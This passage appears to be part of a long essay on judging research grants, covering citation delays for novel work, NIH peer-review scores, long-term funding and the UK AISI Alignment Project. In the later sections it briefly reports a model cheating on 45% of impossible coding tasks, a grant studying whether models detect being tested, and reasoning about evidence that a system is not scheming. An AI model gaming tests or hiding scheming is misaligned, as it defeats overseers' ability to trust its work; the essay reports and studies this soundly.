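| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | No clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 5 | 17% higher | No clear difference |
| 9 | 40% higher | 7% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Highly novel papers did worse than ordinary ones at first but overtook them in the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took nine years to show a clear advantage.

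Highly novel papers were also riskier. After 15 years they had 16% more citations on average than ordinary papers, but the spread around the average was 18% wider. Their odds of being in the most-cited tenth, rather than the middle 80%, were 18% higher than those of ordinary papers, and their odds of being in the least-cited tenth were 15% higher. Moderately novel papers were not more likely to be in the least-cited tenth.

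Much of the late success came from other fields. Even after 15 years, highly novel papers were no more likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited within their own field, but their odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields were 95% higher. A funder that relies on reviewers from the grantee's own field could therefore miss much of a paper's influence, however long it waits.

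### What a three-year review would show

Suppose a funder runs a bold programme and a conventional one, each producing a thousand papers. The papers appear two years after the grants begin, so a review at three years can count only one year of citations. If ten of the conventional programme's papers are among the most-cited 1% in their fields, the table suggests about seven of the bold programme's will be.

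The funder would naturally conclude that the bold programme was doing worse, and might move its money to the conventional one. But 15 years after publication, the bold programme would have about 16 papers in the top 1%, compared with ten for the conventional programme. The funder would have had to wait about six years after making the grants to see any advantage, or 11 years if the papers were only moderately novel.

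Considering the journals would not have corrected the mistake. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers from the previous two years receive, so editors who want to raise it have a reason to avoid work that takes longer to catch on. A funder who treats early citations and prestigious journals as independent signs of quality would be counting much the same bias twice. Even in leading journals, novel papers gained recognition more slowly than other papers.

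Few funders could discover this pattern from their own grants, so most would have to learn it from studies of other people's research. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after 15 years, a funder would need about 6,000 papers of each kind. With a hundred of each, it would expect one or two of either kind to be in the top 1%, and could easily see none.

The pattern also doesn't justify renewing every unusual project that starts slowly. By the odds in the table, a highly novel paper has only a roughly 1.6% chance of reaching the top 1%. As a sign of future success, novelty has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, below the 2.25 needed in the $200,000 example. Comparisons between groups of papers don't show whether early citations are useful within a group, so a funder might still learn something by comparing its bold grants with one another.

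The funder can use a three-year review to check whether a team is working competently, but it should not use the same review to decide whether bold research is worthwhile in general. It can judge that by grants that other funders made 15 years ago. This also avoids most of the wait for its own results, though older grants are a weaker guide if the field has changed.

### How far to trust the finding

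Wang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on their definition of novelty. The most worrying part of that definition is the requirement that another paper reuse a new combination, because it favours ideas that had already caught on to some extent, and nobody can apply it when a paper first appears. But the results held when the researchers relaxed this requirement and when they included more journals. The results also held in the natural sciences and engineering, but several did not in the social sciences and humanities, perhaps because the database covers those fields less well.

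Other measures of unusual research give less favourable results. Azoulay and colleagues (2012) found that medical papers with unusual pairs of subject headings drew citations from a wider range of work, but fewer citations overall. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), who like Wang and colleagues used pairs of cited journals, found that the papers most likely to become highly cited combined some unusual pairs with mostly conventional ones. The delay Wang and colleagues found is therefore better established for new combinations of journals than for bold research in general.

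Their measure misses some original work. A mathematics paper that solves an old problem in a completely new way but cites only the usual journals scores zero. The study also covers only published papers, so it leaves out projects that produced none. If bold projects are more likely to produce no papers, the 18% figure understates their risk.

Novel papers may also differ in quality from ordinary ones. The researchers could not measure quality directly, but they argued that it would not explain the pattern on its own. Worse papers should not do better in the end, and it is hard to see why better papers would start more slowly.

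Citations are only an early measure of what most funders want. Isenson found that scientific knowledge reached weapons designers largely through personal contact, university courses and handbooks, none of which necessarily produces a citation to the original paper. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, or because a topic is fashionable. Fifteen years of citations can show that a paper influenced other researchers, but not whether it was right or whether it benefited anyone outside research.

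## Medical research grants: what reviewers foresee and whether later judging helps

Medical research has the fullest records for checking how well experts predict which grants will succeed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has scored proposals for decades, and its grantees have to acknowledge their grants in their papers, so anyone can match papers to grants. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, and they come late for novel work, but most medical researchers accept them as a rough guide.

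### What a better score predicts

The NIH sends each proposal to a committee of scientists who work in the area. It turns the committee's scores into a percentile rank, with 0 for the best proposals and 100 for the worst, and mostly funds proposals in that order until the money runs out. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared these ranks with the results of 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 through the R01 program, the NIH's main way of funding research projects.

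Li and Agha first compared grants that the same committee had considered in the same year. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 9% fewer papers and 20% fewer citations. Reviewers might have achieved this just by favouring famous applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore allowed for each applicant's earlier papers and citations, degrees, experience, previous grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. Differences of 7% and 15% remained, so the reviewers had seen something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

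The scores were better at predicting exceptional papers. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%, 22% fewer among the most-cited 0.1%, and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. This is encouraging for a funder who depends on rare hits, though the advantage is modest. Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?* that a grant with the best possible score was only about twice as likely to produce a one-in-a-thousand paper as a grant at the tenth percentile. The scores did not help predict which grants would produce papers that hardly anyone cited.

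### One per cent of the variation

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data to argue that the scores were nearly useless. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Only grants with scores of 2 or better had clearly more citations than those ranked below them, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score had produced no citations.

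Fang and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half, with ties counted as 0.5. Scores that separated the halves perfectly would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5. The NIH's scores gave 0.54.

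By the same measure, the referees in the $200,000 example who favoured 70% of good agendas and 20% of bad ones have an area of 0.75. Those who favoured 60% and 30%, whose verdict was worthless to that funder, have an area of 0.65. A yes-or-no verdict with an area of 0.54 might favour 54% of good projects and 46% of bad ones. Its likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, below the 2.25 that the funder in that example needed.

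The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574, because a few grants received thousands. A difference of 44 is less than a tenth of that, and by itself would account for about 0.6% of the variation. Scores can therefore predict a real difference in average citations but very little about any one grant.

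Some disagreement remains, partly because limiting the sample to the best-scored grants, which differ less to begin with, makes any relationship look weaker. Clancy suspects the treatment of extreme cases matters more. Li and Agha measured percentage differences, while Fang and colleagues used raw citation counts, which a few enormous successes can dominate. Clancy prefers the percentage approach but thinks the scores are not very informative by either method.

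Even a weak signal is useful to the NIH because it makes so many decisions. The same signal is almost useless to a foundation deciding whether to renew one alignment project.

### Proposals that nobody funded

Both papers covered only funded grants. Reviewers may be much better at rejecting hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can spot serious flaws. If so, a sample of funded grants leaves out most of the evidence of their skill. It could also leave out their worst mistakes. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically turned down outstanding work, because funded grants with better scores tended to have better results. But that assumes the same pattern holds for unfunded proposals, whose outcomes nobody had observed.

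The 2009 economic stimulus gave the NIH money for proposals that had just missed out, which allowed a partial test of reviewers' judgment. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim, who found that an ordinary grant had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5% of their sample, compared with 4% for a stimulus grant. The reviewers had therefore ranked the proposals roughly correctly. A smaller comparison at the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, with 165 extra grants and 458 ordinary ones, found no clear difference in citations per dollar. Neither study covers proposals that scored too badly to get even stimulus money.

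Machine learning conferences offer a fuller view, because authors usually publish rejected papers elsewhere. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that one leading conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, to see which of them a funder with a few extra places should have chosen. Wang set the number of extra places at 10% of the number of papers the conference had accepted, and compared choosing the papers with the highest average scores, choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and drawing lots.

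Papers with the highest averages later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn by lot. Papers with only one enthusiastic reviewer ranked 1.1 points lower than those drawn by lot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test, Wang paired 698 papers that at least one reviewer had thought good enough to accept with others that had the same average score but no such supporter, and the two groups did equally well.

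Wang's results suggest that funders should give one reviewer's enthusiasm little weight beyond its effect on the average score. This is relevant to "golden tickets", a popular proposal for bolder funding that lets one reviewer rescue an application the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used them since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The results are also relevant to Open Philanthropy's second grant to MIRI, which rested largely on one enthusiastic review.

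These findings don't rule out a benefit from golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket may use it because they know something that a score doesn't capture. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers. He also measured average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, which is easier than judging plans.

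### Howard Hughes investigators

If experts foresee so little, a funder could choose promising people, leave them alone for years, and judge them afterwards. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of US biomedical research, does roughly this. In the 1990s it appointed scientists for five years at a time, usually renewed them at least once, let them change direction without permission, and gave them detailed feedback. An NIH grant was shorter, paid for a particular project, and was hard to renew if the project had failed.

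Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether this produces better science. They compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH. To make the groups more comparable, they gave more weight to prizewinners whose records most resembled those of scientists the institute would choose. They also compared how each group's output changed over time, which removes the effect of any constant difference in ability.

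After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Changes in their topics suggested that they were exploring new lines of work.

The institute may have picked people who were about to do well. The weighting can only adjust for differences that appear in the data. According to the blog Nintil, the best statistical model of who got appointed explained 16% of the variation, so the selection committee could have known a great deal that the researchers did not. If it recognised scientists whose best work was still to come, the difference in their output before and after the appointment would include successes that would have happened anyway.

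Azoulay and colleagues used the flops to answer this objection. If the committee had only picked rising stars, the investigators should have had more hits and fewer flops, whereas people who take bigger risks should have more of both. But the investigators published more papers of every kind. They had 39% more papers and 35% more flops, so about the same share of their papers flopped as in the comparison group, while the share that became major hits was about 40% higher. The flops therefore show that the investigators did not become more cautious, but are weaker evidence that they took larger risks.

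The institute also gave its investigators more money than an ordinary grant provides, along with more time, freedom and feedback. The comparison supports generous, patient funding of excellent scientists as a package, but it cannot show which parts mattered, so a funder who copied only the five-year wait might not get the same results.

### Why an early penalty discourages exploration

Theory suggests that the timing of the judgement matters. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) analysed a worker who has two rounds and can use either a conventional method with a known success rate or a new one. The new method is initially less likely to succeed, but the worker can use it again if it works and return to the old method if it fails.

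In a simple case, the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. A researcher who keeps to the conventional method can expect 1.0 successes over the two rounds. A researcher who tries the new method can expect 0.4 successes in the first round. In the second they can expect 0.7, because there is a 40% chance that they have found a method that always works and a 60% chance that they go back to one that works half the time. The total is 1.1, so the funder would like researchers to try the new method.

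A researcher who will lose the grant after an early failure has reason not to explore. Exploring gives a 40% chance of surviving the first review, compared with 50% for the conventional method. If the funder looks only at the second round, exploring gives a 70% chance of a good review, and the conventional method still gives 50%. Reviewing later doesn't change the science, but it makes exploring, the more valuable choice, also the safer one for the researcher's career.

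The order of successes and failures also tells the funder something about what the researcher did:

| Result of the two rounds | Chance if the researcher explored | Chance if not |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 40% | 25% |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% |
| Failure, then failure | 30% | 25% |
| Success, then failure | 0% | 25% |

An early success followed by a failure is the worst sign here, because only the conventional method can produce it. Manso found that the best contract for encouraging exploration pays more for a failure followed by a success than for the reverse. If the new method is very likely to fail, even someone who fails twice may earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. In his summary of the work, *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso gives academic tenure as an example of an arrangement that protects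 people in this way.

A funder that tolerates early failure must also reward later success, because people who do no work fail too. Its promises must also be credible. Manso showed that a series of short contracts can't replace one long contract, and sometimes can't induce exploration at all. The funder may therefore have to commit to supporting people for longer than it would choose to after seeing their early results.

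In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on volunteers who ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that made decent profits in the business district. Selling near the school could earn more, but it needed a different recipe, so volunteers who moved there usually lost money at first. Ederer and Manso paid some volunteers a fixed wage, some a share of all their profits, and some a share of only their profits from the last ten rounds.

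Of the volunteers paid only for the last ten rounds, 80% ended up at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for every round. The 80% figure fell to 45% when the researchers threatened to end the game early if the first ten rounds went badly, but rose to 65% when they also promised a payment to anyone dismissed. All the groups came from the same pool of volunteers, so this experiment largely avoids the objection to the Howard Hughes comparison. But the lemonade sellers learned their profits after every round, and few scientists get feedback that often.

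### How reviewers treat risk at renewal

More recent work suggests that NIH reviewers do impose the kind of penalty that Manso warned about. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 and asked which grants the NIH renewed. They measured risk in four ways, all based on the papers that the grant had already produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

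| Sign of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Extreme results, either very good or very bad | 9.5 points lower |
| Papers that displaced earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| A change of direction from the researcher's own past work | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics far from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points lower |

The safest grants had a renewal rate of roughly 42–46%, so the largest of these gaps is about a quarter of that rate. The penalty was greater for new investigators, who have the least to fall back on. Novel grants were renewed more often than others, which suggests that reviewers like new ideas but not uncertain ones. Consistent with this, Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, ran an experiment in which scientists scored proposals using made-up reviewer comments. A proposal's risks predicted the scores better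 than its strengths did.

Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that some penalty could be justified, since many risky projects deserve to end. They argue that it is probably too large, partly because the risky grants that the NIH renewed later received more citations in patents than the safe ones. This result would be expected if reviewers held risky work to a higher standard. But the comparison includes only the risky grants that met that standard, and those that narrowly missed it might have done much worse.

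### The price of patience

A funder that judges late keeps funding failing teams for longer. Suppose it gives each team $200,000 a year, four in ten teams are good, and all the value comes from good teams that complete five years. Waiting until the end to judge them would cost $1 million per team. If the funder reviewed them after three years and could tell exactly which were failing, the average cost would fall to $760,000 with no loss of value, and the same budget would support 32% more teams. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the extra freedom made each team at least 32% more productive.

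The result changes if the reviewers make mistakes. After three years, the 70/20 referees would keep seven in ten of the good teams and two in ten of the bad ones. The average cost would again be $760,000, but the funder would lose 30% of its successes. It would get about 9% more value per dollar by waiting, even if waiting did not change what anyone worked on. So waiting costs less when early verdicts are poor, and the NIH's record suggests they often are.

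Longer appointments still slow a funder's learning. Over 15 years, a funder that makes five-year appointments sees the results of its choices three times, while one that makes three-year grants sees them five times. A funder that has also promised not to punish early failure cannot act immediately on the bad news it receives.

### What carries over to alignment

Alignment funders should not expect their reviewers to rank good proposals more accurately than the NIH's do. The NIH's committees specialise in established fields, and the citations they are predicting come from scientists much like themselves. Alignment reviewers have less settled standards, and as with MIRI, their errors may be correlated. But the NIH's funded grants had all survived tough competition, while small alignment funds consider many applications from newcomers, which probably vary more in quality. Alignment reviewers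 may therefore separate strong applicants from weak ones better than the NIH's 0.54 suggests.

Alignment funders could hardly learn from their own records whether their scores predict which grants turn out well. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an area under the curve of 0.54 from random guessing, a funder would need about 1,600 grants with known outcomes. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 in total. Even if it had known the true value of every grant, and its scores were as good as the NIH's, it would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting that they were better than random.

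Manso's argument about early penalties applies to alignment as much as to medicine. Someone on a six-month grant who has to show results before the next application has good reason to choose a topic that will quickly produce a paper. But small funders are badly placed to fix this. Scientists can rely on the Howard Hughes institute's promise of several years' support because it has a large endowment and a long record of keeping such promises. A fund that depends on each year's donations, and may close, can't credibly promise to overlook a bad first year. The institute also chose people who had already shown what they could do, so its results are weak evidence about giving newcomers the same freedom.

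The greatest difficulty is that exploration depends on feedback. In Manso's model, the researcher finds out after one round whether the new method works, and only then decides whether to continue. Without that knowledge, the new method in the example is no longer worth trying. A researcher who uses it for both rounds can expect 0.8 successes, and one who tries it once and then goes back regardless can expect 0.9, compared with 1.0 for one who never tries it. If the 70/20 referees advised the researcher after the first round, the expected total would be 0.98, still slightly below 1.0.

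The case for patience is therefore strongest for alignment research that experiments can test, such as a new way of detecting deception in existing models. The researchers will see their failures within months, and a funder who doesn't punish those failures gives them a reason to admit them and change course. The funder could commission a yearly outside review and send it to the researchers, but promise not to use it for renewal decisions until the end of the term. For work on the definition of agency, a longer grant gives researchers time to think, but when it ends, both they and the funder may still not know whether they should have stopped.

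## The UK's Alignment Project: sixty grants not yet judged

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. It announced the fund's first 60 grants in February 2026. Most of the researchers are still partway through their work, so the fund can decide how to judge most of the results before seeing them.

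### Sixty projects from 800 applications

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and a "research sponsor" from the institute helped each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The winners come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million available includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. If the 60 projects share all of it, the average grant is £450,000, more than ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

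The programme is exploratory. UK AISI said it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, and the winning projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. This makes the results harder to judge, because if UK AISI is right, the community will probably underrate the results too.

Success would also be easier to recognise in some projects than in others. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers, researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, which they can compare with the results. They also hope to steer training towards aligned solutions, but that will be harder to judge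 because somebody has to decide which solutions are aligned.

Another grant pays five researchers for two years to study whether AI models can tell when people are testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). A reliable way to measure or weaken this ability would count as a success, and other laboratories could try it on their own models.

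Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford is more abstract. It aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Other mathematicians will be able to check his derivations, but the grant's value depends mostly on whether real training resembles the model, which derivations cannot establish.

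### Monthly reports and a missing second round

The fund pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the programme's own team reads each final report and decides whether the grantee achieved the agreed outcomes. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that projects should generally last 6 to 24 months and that monitoring typically includes monthly calls with the research sponsor. Grantees can deliver papers, code, experiments or prototypes. If a team cannot finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back unless the team has valid reasons.

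These are sensible terms for public money, and the fund will quickly see which teams deliver. But a paper counts as a deliverable whether it wrongly supports an idea or correctly refutes it. A team that discovers in its fourth month that its approach is hopeless may carry on to avoid a dispute about repayment. The fund could prevent this by stating that a well-documented dead end is a valid reason to stop.

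UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Some of the people who ran the first round have also left. The founders of Resolution, the new alignment research organisation, include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, two members of the alignment team that ran the fund.

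In the $200,000 example, a verdict was valuable because the funder still had $10 million to grant. The Alignment Project has no second round in view for its results to guide, but they could still inform other grants by UK AISI and its partners if somebody publishes them in a usable form. The departures make it more urgent to write down what the selectors expected of each project.

At least one project has produced a paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which came out in September, seven months after the announcement. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning. The paper acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, so the paper alone doesn't show which grant made the work possible, or whether the team needed both.

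### Errors that reviewers share

In May 2026, four researchers at UK AISI, including Irving and Pfau, argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that people are systematically bad at judging some of the most important tasks in alignment research. The paper is about plans to have AI systems do this research, but much of its argument also applies to grants.

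They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has succeeded. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, though people may still judge it well. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. The worrying tasks are fuzzy and also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgements of them are wrong in a consistent direction. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

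Science has often recovered from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, and that it may come too late in alignment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A drug trial in patients gives direct evidence but may kill them, while an experiment in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in patients. AI companies can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback on whether a system makes money, but alignment researchers may have no equivalent.

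Bowkis and colleagues also show how correct findings can lead to a false conclusion. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). All ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, so someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the estimated chance of scheming is 20% before reading the papers, and each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024 and would lower the estimate to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten results would be just as likely if the system were scheming. The combined ratio is then just under 10, and the estimate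 is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. More papers based on the same theory could never raise the ratio above 10.

A funder could make the same mistake with its grants. If the Alignment Project's team receives sixty satisfactory final reports, it might conclude that the programme as a whole has made AI safer. But the same few people will have read all the reports, and many of the projects may assume that today's models are a good guide to later ones.

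### Which of these problems need AI

Bowkis and colleagues say that people make these errors too, whether they do the research or only review it. They list allocating resources between research directions among the tasks that people judge badly, and they compare people who oversee AI researchers to a funding body evaluating a grant's results. A reader of the note on feedback took this further, saying that governments, company heads and philanthropists may have to accept an expert's word that a safety argument holds, as the US Army once accepted physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

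Other parts of the argument apply mainly to research done by AI. Training rewards an AI system for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Grantees also want approval, but they aren't trained on thousands of reviewers' ratings. An AI system may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Copies of the same system are likely to share errors, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to read. Eventually their arguments may become too complex for people to follow.

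Grantees already use AI, so the two cases overlap. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that its team used AI to help think of ideas, run experiments and draft parts of the paper, mostly appendices, and that the team supervised the research. The mistakes of sixty teams from different disciplines should be fairly independent, but less so if most of the teams rely on the same two or three AI models.

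Bowkis and colleagues argue carefully but give little direct evidence for the most important part of their argument. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. They accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and people did catch this cheating. Nobody can count the errors that everyone misses, but Bowkis and colleagues propose studying them indirectly, by having people without the relevant expertise judge work that an expert can mark reliably. A funder could use a similar test to estimate how often its own reviewers are right.

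### The case for proof and experiment

Resolution is more hopeful, although Irving and Pfau also helped write the warning. It argues that theory and experiment filter out false progress in different ways, so researchers who alternate between them will catch more mistakes. Suppose a valuable idea passes each check 80% of the time and a worthless one passes 20% of the time. Passing one check then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and passing two independent checks has a ratio of 16, well above the 2.25 that the hypothetical funder needed.

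Theory and experiment are less independent as checks if both rest on the same mistaken assumption. Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce. It hopes to prove that certain training methods become safe with enough time and data, but only under assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy. Researchers still have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

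Cryptography offers some encouragement because its researchers turned vague ideas about secrecy into precise definitions and then into systems people use. The founders of a new research institute, several of them from cryptography, hope to do the same for AI safety. They argue in RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* that testing can find failures but cannot show that important kinds are absent. A proof can rule out a whole class of failures if its assumptions hold.

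Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The funder committed $108 million outright and made the other $52 million conditional on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving can easily check both conditions, but they will show whether Resolution can grow without showing whether its research is right.

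### Faster proofs

AI has greatly shortened the wait for some mathematical results. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In 2026 an AI system disproved the conjecture. Resolution describes developers running such systems unattended on a large set of well-defined problems. When an AI system writes its proof in a formal language, another program can check every step, so a funder doesn't need to find a referee who can follow the proof.

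A funder of mathematical alignment research could benefit a great deal from this. In the $200,000 example, the 70/20 verdict is worth 0.44 units if it arrives after five years and 0.85 units if it arrives after one. Refutations may be especially useful. If an agenda depends on an unproved conjecture, a funder could pay for an AI system to try to refute the conjecture before paying for years of work that assumes it. Automation can also speed up experiments, and Resolution says that coding agents have been good enough for this since late 2025.

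Experts would still have to judge whether Van Roy's model describes real AI systems, because no proof can settle that the way a proof settles Erdős's question. A verdict of the 60/30 kind would be worth nothing to the invented funder, however soon it arrived. AI could help indirectly by deriving testable predictions from the model. Proving a theorem was early evidence of a team's unusual ability when it took years of skilled work, but it is weaker evidence if most teams can get a proof from an AI system.

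### What the programme could record now

The Alignment Project could still collect much better evidence about its grants. Delay and ambiguity are not the only problems it faces. People who know how a project turned out tend to misremember what they expected and to choose standards that fit the result (hindsight), and they may credit a grant with work that would have happened anyway (attribution). The table gives rough costs for five remedies, assuming that a day of a qualified person's time costs £500:

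| Remedy | Main fault it repairs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three people's forecasts for each of the 60 projects | Hindsight | £12,000 |
| A verdict rule for each project, fixed in advance | Hindsight and some ambiguity | £15,000 |
| Following the 41 shortlisted teams that did not win | Attribution | £20,500 |
| Two judges who don't know which teams won | Ambiguity due to judges' loyalties | £50,500 |
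| Prizes after results are known | Delay | £2.7 million |

The estimates assume an hour for each forecast, half a day for each verdict rule, a day for each losing team, and half a day for each judge to assess each of the 101 teams. The prizes would take a tenth of the fund. The other four remedies together would cost £98,000, less than 0.4% of the fund.

Coefficient Giving's staff already forecast how their grants will turn out. The Alignment Project could ask the people who chose the winners, including those who have since left, how likely each project is to reach a specific result by a specific date. Sixty forecasts are too few to reveal small differences in skill, but they can expose serious overconfidence. If the forecasters give every project a 50% chance and only 18 succeed, they were almost certainly too optimistic, assuming the projects succeed or fail independently. If each project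 really had a 50% chance, 18 or fewer would succeed only about once in 750 times.

A verdict rule for the optimiser project might be that it succeeds if a team outside Stanford finds the predicted distribution in a model of a certain size by the end of 2028. For Van Roy's project, the rule could be that the mathematical model must predict the outcome of a training experiment that nobody has yet run. Such rules stop people from changing the standard later, but they reduce ambiguity only if the chosen result is a good sign of the project's value.

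*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a trial of such rules that is still under way. Gracia's company, Loxyn, has a tool that predicts which medical research topics will grow, meaning that the number of papers published each year triples within about three years and reaches at least 100. The company has stored six lists of predictions and published a digital fingerprint of each, so that people can later check that nobody altered the list. It will judge the predictions in 2029 and 2030, and has promised to publish the result even if the tool does no better than chance. The Alignment Project could protect its grantees in the same way, by publishing the fingerprints of its forecasts now and the forecasts themselves once the projects end.

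Gracia also shows how much a tool's measured success depends on the comparison. In a test on past data, 85 of the tool's 120 picks became champions. Random picks from all the topics in the database would have included about 2 champions, and random picks from the tool's own list of candidates about 27, so the tool looks 47 times better than chance by the first standard and three times better by the second. For the same reason, the Alignment Project should compare its winners with the other shortlisted teams, not with alignment researchers in general. Hindsight also raised the score in an earlier version of the test, where the combination of methods the developers chose after seeing the scores found 88 champions, compared with 82 for the one they chose without seeing them.

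The same preprint compares the tool with eight research funders. Between 21% and 36% of the twenty topics named in the most grants from each funder became champions, compared with 71% of the tool's picks and 22% of random ones. This is only weak evidence that funders choose badly. The company developed its tool already knowing the past results and has not published how it works. Matching topics by name may miss grants that describe them in other words. Funders also don't aim to pick topics on which the number of papers will triple, and a topic that already attracts many grants may be too large to grow that fast.

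The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out are the best available guide to what the winners would have done without the money, and they had similar help from research sponsors. Following these teams should be feasible, since Haining Wang traced most of the papers in his study of conference rejections. But the numbers are again small. If half the winners and 30% of the others eventually publish the result they proposed, the fund would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers also rated the winners' proposals higher, so some of the gap would reflect quality rather than money. A future round could avoid this problem by choosing at random among proposals near the cut-off.

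Medical trials often use assessors who don't know which treatment each patient received. The Alignment Project could similarly remove names and acknowledgements from the work of all 101 teams and ask outside experts to rate it. This would stop the programme's staff from favouring projects they had chosen and advised. It would not correct errors that the experts share, and some experts would recognise the work anyway. The programme could check how often this happened by asking the experts to guess which teams had won grants.

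A funder that offers a prize pays for results after they have proved useful, so it does not have to predict them. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. John Harrison's watch passed its second sea trial in 1764, but he argued with the judges for years and received the last of his money only in 1773. The longitude prize had a measurable target, which alignment often lacks.

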